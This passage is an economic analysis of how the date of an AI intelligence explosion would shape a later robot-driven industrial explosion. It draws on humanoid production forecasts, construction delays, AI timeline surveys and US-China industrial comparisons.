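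Forecasts that ignore the generation time can be absurd. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as in 2025. Extending their experience curves to that number gives a doubling time of a few days in the conservative case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the aggressive one. They use this extrapolation only to argue that growth could become as fast as that of living things before the planet filled up, and they acknowledge that it leaves out factories and infrastructure.

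A fixed construction delay would slow growth long before then. If the delay averaged 2.6 months, machines that cost a hundredth as much to make would shorten the doubling time from a year to about 26 days. The doubling time would fall a hundredfold, to less than four days, only if the construction delay also fell a hundredfold, to about 19 hours.

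## How the date of the intelligence explosion changes the start

If the intelligence explosion came in 2028, there would be perhaps 200,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots for AI systems to control. If it came in 2040, there might be 6 to 60 million. A later explosion would therefore shorten the wait before factories could run without people. It would shorten the doubling time after that by less, because the doubling time depends mainly on how much buildings and heavy machinery cost and how long they take to build. After an early explosion, AI could use the longer wait to redesign production, so capital might double faster once automated factories started.

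### When forecasters expect it

Forecasters usually predict milestones that would come shortly before or during the intelligence explosion rather than its date, and they define these milestones very differently.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

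In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its simplest method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

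The present speed-up is uncertain. METR, which tests AI systems, measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought its study understated the effect. Anthropic's employees reported an average of four times. But starting from 1.04 would delay the result only to spring 2030, so the five-month doubling time matters more than the starting value. A third forecaster in the group, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

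The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published in June 2026, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

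The stricter definition explains only part of the difference. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental work, which is about as demanding as the stricter definition. Taking automated hardware research into account, Halstead thinks this is unlikely to happen more than five years after an Automated Coder.

None of these milestones includes physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could become "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems, robots, mines and factories could keep expanding even if every person died. An industrial explosion requires slightly less, since it could begin while a few people still repaired machines.

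| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | median mid-2030 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | median 2047 |
| Experts | AGI, if before 2100 | median 2050 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | more likely than not within 10 years |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | median 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance of never |

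An explosion in 2028 would match the fastest of these forecasts, and one in 2032 would fit the views of people who expect some delay between automated coding and the explosion. An explosion in 2040 would still be earlier than most of the surveyed experts expect.

The intelligence explosion might also come in 2040 because people chose to delay it. On the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, two members of the AI Futures Project discussed their plan to delay superintelligence until that year. Under the plan, each citizen would receive $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Payments that large imply that production would expand enormously before superintelligence exists, so the industrial explosion would come before the intelligence explosion.

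### Robots on hand in 2028, 2032 and 2040

Counterpoint expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, which would bring the number ever built to about 70,000. Shipments are doubling every six or seven months, but electric-car sales and solar installations took roughly one and a half to three years to double during their booms. Doubling times of one year and three years are therefore reasonable fast and slow cases for growth before an intelligence explosion.

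| End of year | Built that year, doubling yearly | Total built | Built that year, doubling every three years | Total built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 200,000 | 370,000 | 80,000 | 210,000 |
| 2032 | 3.2 million | 6.4 million | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 2040 | 6.4 million (held at the 2033 level) | 57 million | 1.3 million | 6 million |

Yearly doubling could not continue until 2040, because production would then reach 820 million humanoids a year, which would cost $16 trillion even at Tesla's target price of $20,000 each. Gearboxes would run short much earlier. Today's gearbox supply is enough for at most 500,000 robots a year, and Denain and Rivière expect it to quadruple by 2030. If it then doubled every two years, it would be enough for 5.7 million robots in 2033, fewer than the 6.4 million in the projection.

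The table therefore holds production steady from 2033. This is cautious, because if gearbox output kept growing at the same pace, it would support more than 60 million humanoids a year by 2040. But the totals also include worn-out robots. If each robot lasted five years, the 2040 totals would fall to about 32 million and 4 million, a loss of less than one doubling.

Industrial robots would add to these numbers. At the recent growth rate of 9% a year, the 5 million in factories in 2025 would grow to 6.5 million in 2028, 9 million in 2032 and 18 million in 2040.

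### How much waiting a larger stock saves

Starting with n times as many robots saves log₂ n doublings, so starting with ten times as many saves about 3.3. How much time this saves depends on how fast companies could build robots after the explosion. Denain and Rivière's estimates for a surge in demand imply that humanoid production could double every 7 to 11 months.

The table applies that pace to the stock of robots and uses 20 million humanoids as a rough marker. Binder's model of the US economy reaches that number about four years after full automation. The calculation leaves out worn-out robots and the months companies would need to build their first new factories.

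| Explosion at the end of | Doubling time of production before it | Doublings saved compared with 2028 | Wait for 20 million humanoids | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | – | 3.4 to 5.3 years | mid-2032 to spring 2034 |
| 2032 | 1 year | 4.1 | 1 to 1.5 years | end of 2033 to mid-2034 |
| 2040 | 1 year until 2033 | 7.3 | none | early 2035, before the explosion |
| 2028 | 3 years | – | 3.8 to 6 years | late 2032 to the end of 2034 |
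| 2032 | 3 years | 1.9 | 2.7 to 4.3 years | late 2035 to spring 2037 |
| 2040 | 3 years | 4.8 | 1 to 1.6 years | early to mid-2042 |

If humanoid robot production doubles every year regardless of when the intelligence explosion happens, an explosion in 2028 would bring the total to 20 million robots only one to three years sooner than an explosion in 2040. If production grows slowly until AI creates demand for robots, the difference is seven to ten years.

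A later intelligence explosion would shorten the wait for robots after it, but the robots wouldn't arrive at an earlier date. Companies would take four years of ordinary growth to do what they could do in two or three years of very high demand.

Lee would consider all these waits too short. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a robot with human abilities and 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this on his reporting about machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he saw small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to replace most taxis with them.

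Cotra replies that a lack of intelligence held robots back, as she thinks it did self-driving cars. If AI became good enough to control existing robots, it might already have many to use. Lee's delivery robots are a good warning about maintenance costs and thin profits, but they are weaker evidence about a machine that could replace most manual workers, because companies would have a far stronger reason to build it.

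More robots would still add little to the world's capital. At $20,000 each, 57 million humanoids would be worth $1.1 trillion, less than 0.3% of the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that Davidson assumes the world has. Starting with seven doublings of the robot stock already complete would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the work of building steelworks and power stations.

Automated plants that make machinery and building materials would help more. In the simple model where an automated sector grows at 0.6 per year, the first doubling of output takes 4.5 years if the sector starts from nothing. It would take 4.3 years if automated plants already made up 1% of the economy's capital, and about three years if they made up 10%.

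### What else a later start would bring

More years before the explosion would also give companies time to train AI on physical work. To illustrate the difficulty, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks other people might need decades to restart the factories, because the industry's workers know things about individual machines that nobody has written down.

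Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on the most valuable of these jobs, because automating them is profitable, or that AI would be clever enough to work them out by trial and error. The first answer requires enough time for that training, so it is more plausible if the explosion comes late. After an explosion in 2028, AI would have to rely more on trial and error.

Experience and trained control software mostly affect the starting date. They let factories run without people sooner, but a factory that needs the same steel and building time still takes as long to copy. A later start would raise the growth rate only if capital were cheaper by then, construction were faster, or machines could run for more of the week.

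Cheaper solar power would raise the growth rate only a little. In Binder's all-solar economy, the fall in costs projected between 2030 and 2035 shortens the doubling time by about a month, and cheaper solar matters only if fuel is scarce or governments restrict its use. Already having more solar farms would also save time at the start, because power supply is slow to expand.

The effect of cheaper computing depends on how much computation a worker's mental tasks need. At Carlsmith's central estimate, computing is already a small part of the capital, so lowering its cost would make hardly any difference. If the tasks need a hundred times as much, 12 years of chips improving at their usual pace would cut the data-centre cost of replacing a dollar of yearly wages from $5 to about 8 cents. An economy that would grow slowly after an explosion in 2028 could then grow much faster after one in 2040.

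Ordinary industrial progress might instead slow the doubling of capital. If companies kept replacing workers with machinery as they did between 1947 and 2017, another 12 years would lower the maximum growth rate by about 11%, lengthening a one-year doubling time to 13.5 months. An automated economy could return to simpler methods, but it would have to build new plants.

The explosion might also be late because better software is not enough to cause one. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

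- by writing better AI software, where the main delay is about three months to train a new system
- by designing better chips, which takes many months to put into production
- by building more chip factories with robots, which takes years

The paper gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating. Adding better chip designs raises it to about 75%, and adding robot-built factories raises it to about 90%. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war.

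If better software and chip design are not enough to cause an intelligence explosion, AI progress will take off only once robots can build chip factories. There would then be no gap between the intelligence explosion and the industrial one, because each would need the other. According to the paper, such a late explosion would probably start at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, and reach doubling times of months or less only afterward.

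### What AI could do during a longer wait

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that once AGI exists in data centres, a lack of physical bodies and infrastructure will be the main limit on its effect on the world. If the explosion comes early, AI could be limited in this way for several years, while it directs human workers and designs factories, machine tools and construction methods for robots that companies have not yet built.

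The rough formula that gives research and production equal weight suggests how much this could matter. If AI research effort grew fivefold a year while production hardly grew, costs would fall by a factor of 5^(t/6) in t years. Suppose capital would double in a year with today's methods and builders were no quicker than in Binder's estimate. In the case where humanoid production doubles yearly, capital would then start out with these doubling times:

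- about four to six months after an explosion in 2028, following a wait of 3.4 to 5.3 years
- about nine months after an explosion in 2032, following a wait of 1 to 1.5 years

Both cases reach 20 million robots by about 2034, so the earlier explosion gives more research time with almost no delay. These figures assume an economy that already makes mostly machinery and buildings. Converting today's economy would take several years after either explosion, and AI could do research in those years too. The earlier explosion's advantage would therefore shrink by the time capital was doubling quickly.

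Research might also achieve less than the formula implies, because people would have to do most of the physical experiments during the wait. Davidson and Hadshar expect AIs to direct human labour in this period.

Lee thinks AI could run a society with human workers wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because somebody has to be at each mine and each damaged cable to do the 1% of the work that machines can't. If people refused and robots were still a long way off, AI would produce many designs but could test few of them.

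Cotra suggests that AI might not need ordinary robots. Very capable AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If that were possible within a few years, the number of humanoids at the time of the explosion would hardly matter, and an early explosion would bring fast growth sooner. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks this could plausibly take decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so the case for a fast early start rests mainly on redesigning ordinary factories.

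### Who would start ahead

The country with the best AI may not have the most robots. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. That is about 32 times as many as the rest of the world, or a lead of five doublings. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, about 1.4 times as many as all other countries together, which is a lead of only half a doubling. Industrial robots are the better guide to manufacturing capacity, because most humanoids don't yet do factory work.

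China's advantage in construction would affect the growth rate as well as the starting point. Denain and Rivière's fastest building times for China imply an average delay of about four months, and their figure of two years or more for most Western countries implies about a year. In the one-industry model of construction delays, machines that would double in 12 months with the shorter delay would take 16 months with the longer one. After four years, industry would have grown 16-fold with the shorter delay and eightfold with the longer one.

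Chinese robot makers also have their suppliers and customers nearby, which lets them improve parts faster than Japan's more scattered gearbox makers can. AI could shorten planning and construction in other countries, but projects would still need permits.

The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones and estimates China's share of computing power at 12%. In the 2028 case, if the gap stayed at seven months, China would have similar AI years before anyone had 20 million robots. On the rough formula for research, a seven-month lead at fivefold yearly growth would make capital only about 15% cheaper, a smaller advantage than building factories in eight months instead of two years.

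But the American lead could grow. A country with eight times the computing power could run far more AI researchers, and that advantage would add up if the intelligence explosion were several years away. The lead could also disappear suddenly if China stole a leading American company's AI model, which Kokotajlo thinks is quite plausible. A stolen model would be worth more in China, which has more factories.

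The type of explosion also affects where it starts and who is involved, according to Forethought's paper. If software improvements were enough, the explosion would most likely begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If it also needed better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would play a larger role. If it needed robot-built factories, China and the Gulf states might be heavily involved, because they have a strong industrial base and looser regulation.

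Davidson and MacAskill discussed the same question on Forethought's *ForeCast* in January 2026. They think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. They also discussed why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in industrial growth, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

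A government with the power to make people save might have an advantage. In Binder's model, the first doubling would come more than a year sooner if a government made its country invest as much as industry could absorb, instead of 30% of GDP.

An authoritarian government might also hope to replace markets with AI planning. A listener commented on Forethought's page for the episode that AI could probably do the calculations that markets do, but would find it harder to learn what people want and what they would accept in return for their work. This is a strong objection to planning a consumer economy, but a weaker one for the early doublings, when most new output would be machinery, metals and power stations, and a planner would mainly need to know what factories required.

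If the intelligence explosion came early, the country that led in AI would have several years to build factories or buy robots before industrial growth took off anywhere. If it came late, that period might last a year or less, so the countries with the most factories and the fastest builders would start ahead. Today that would favour China, but the ranking of countries could change before 2040, since China's stock of industrial robots recently doubled in three years.
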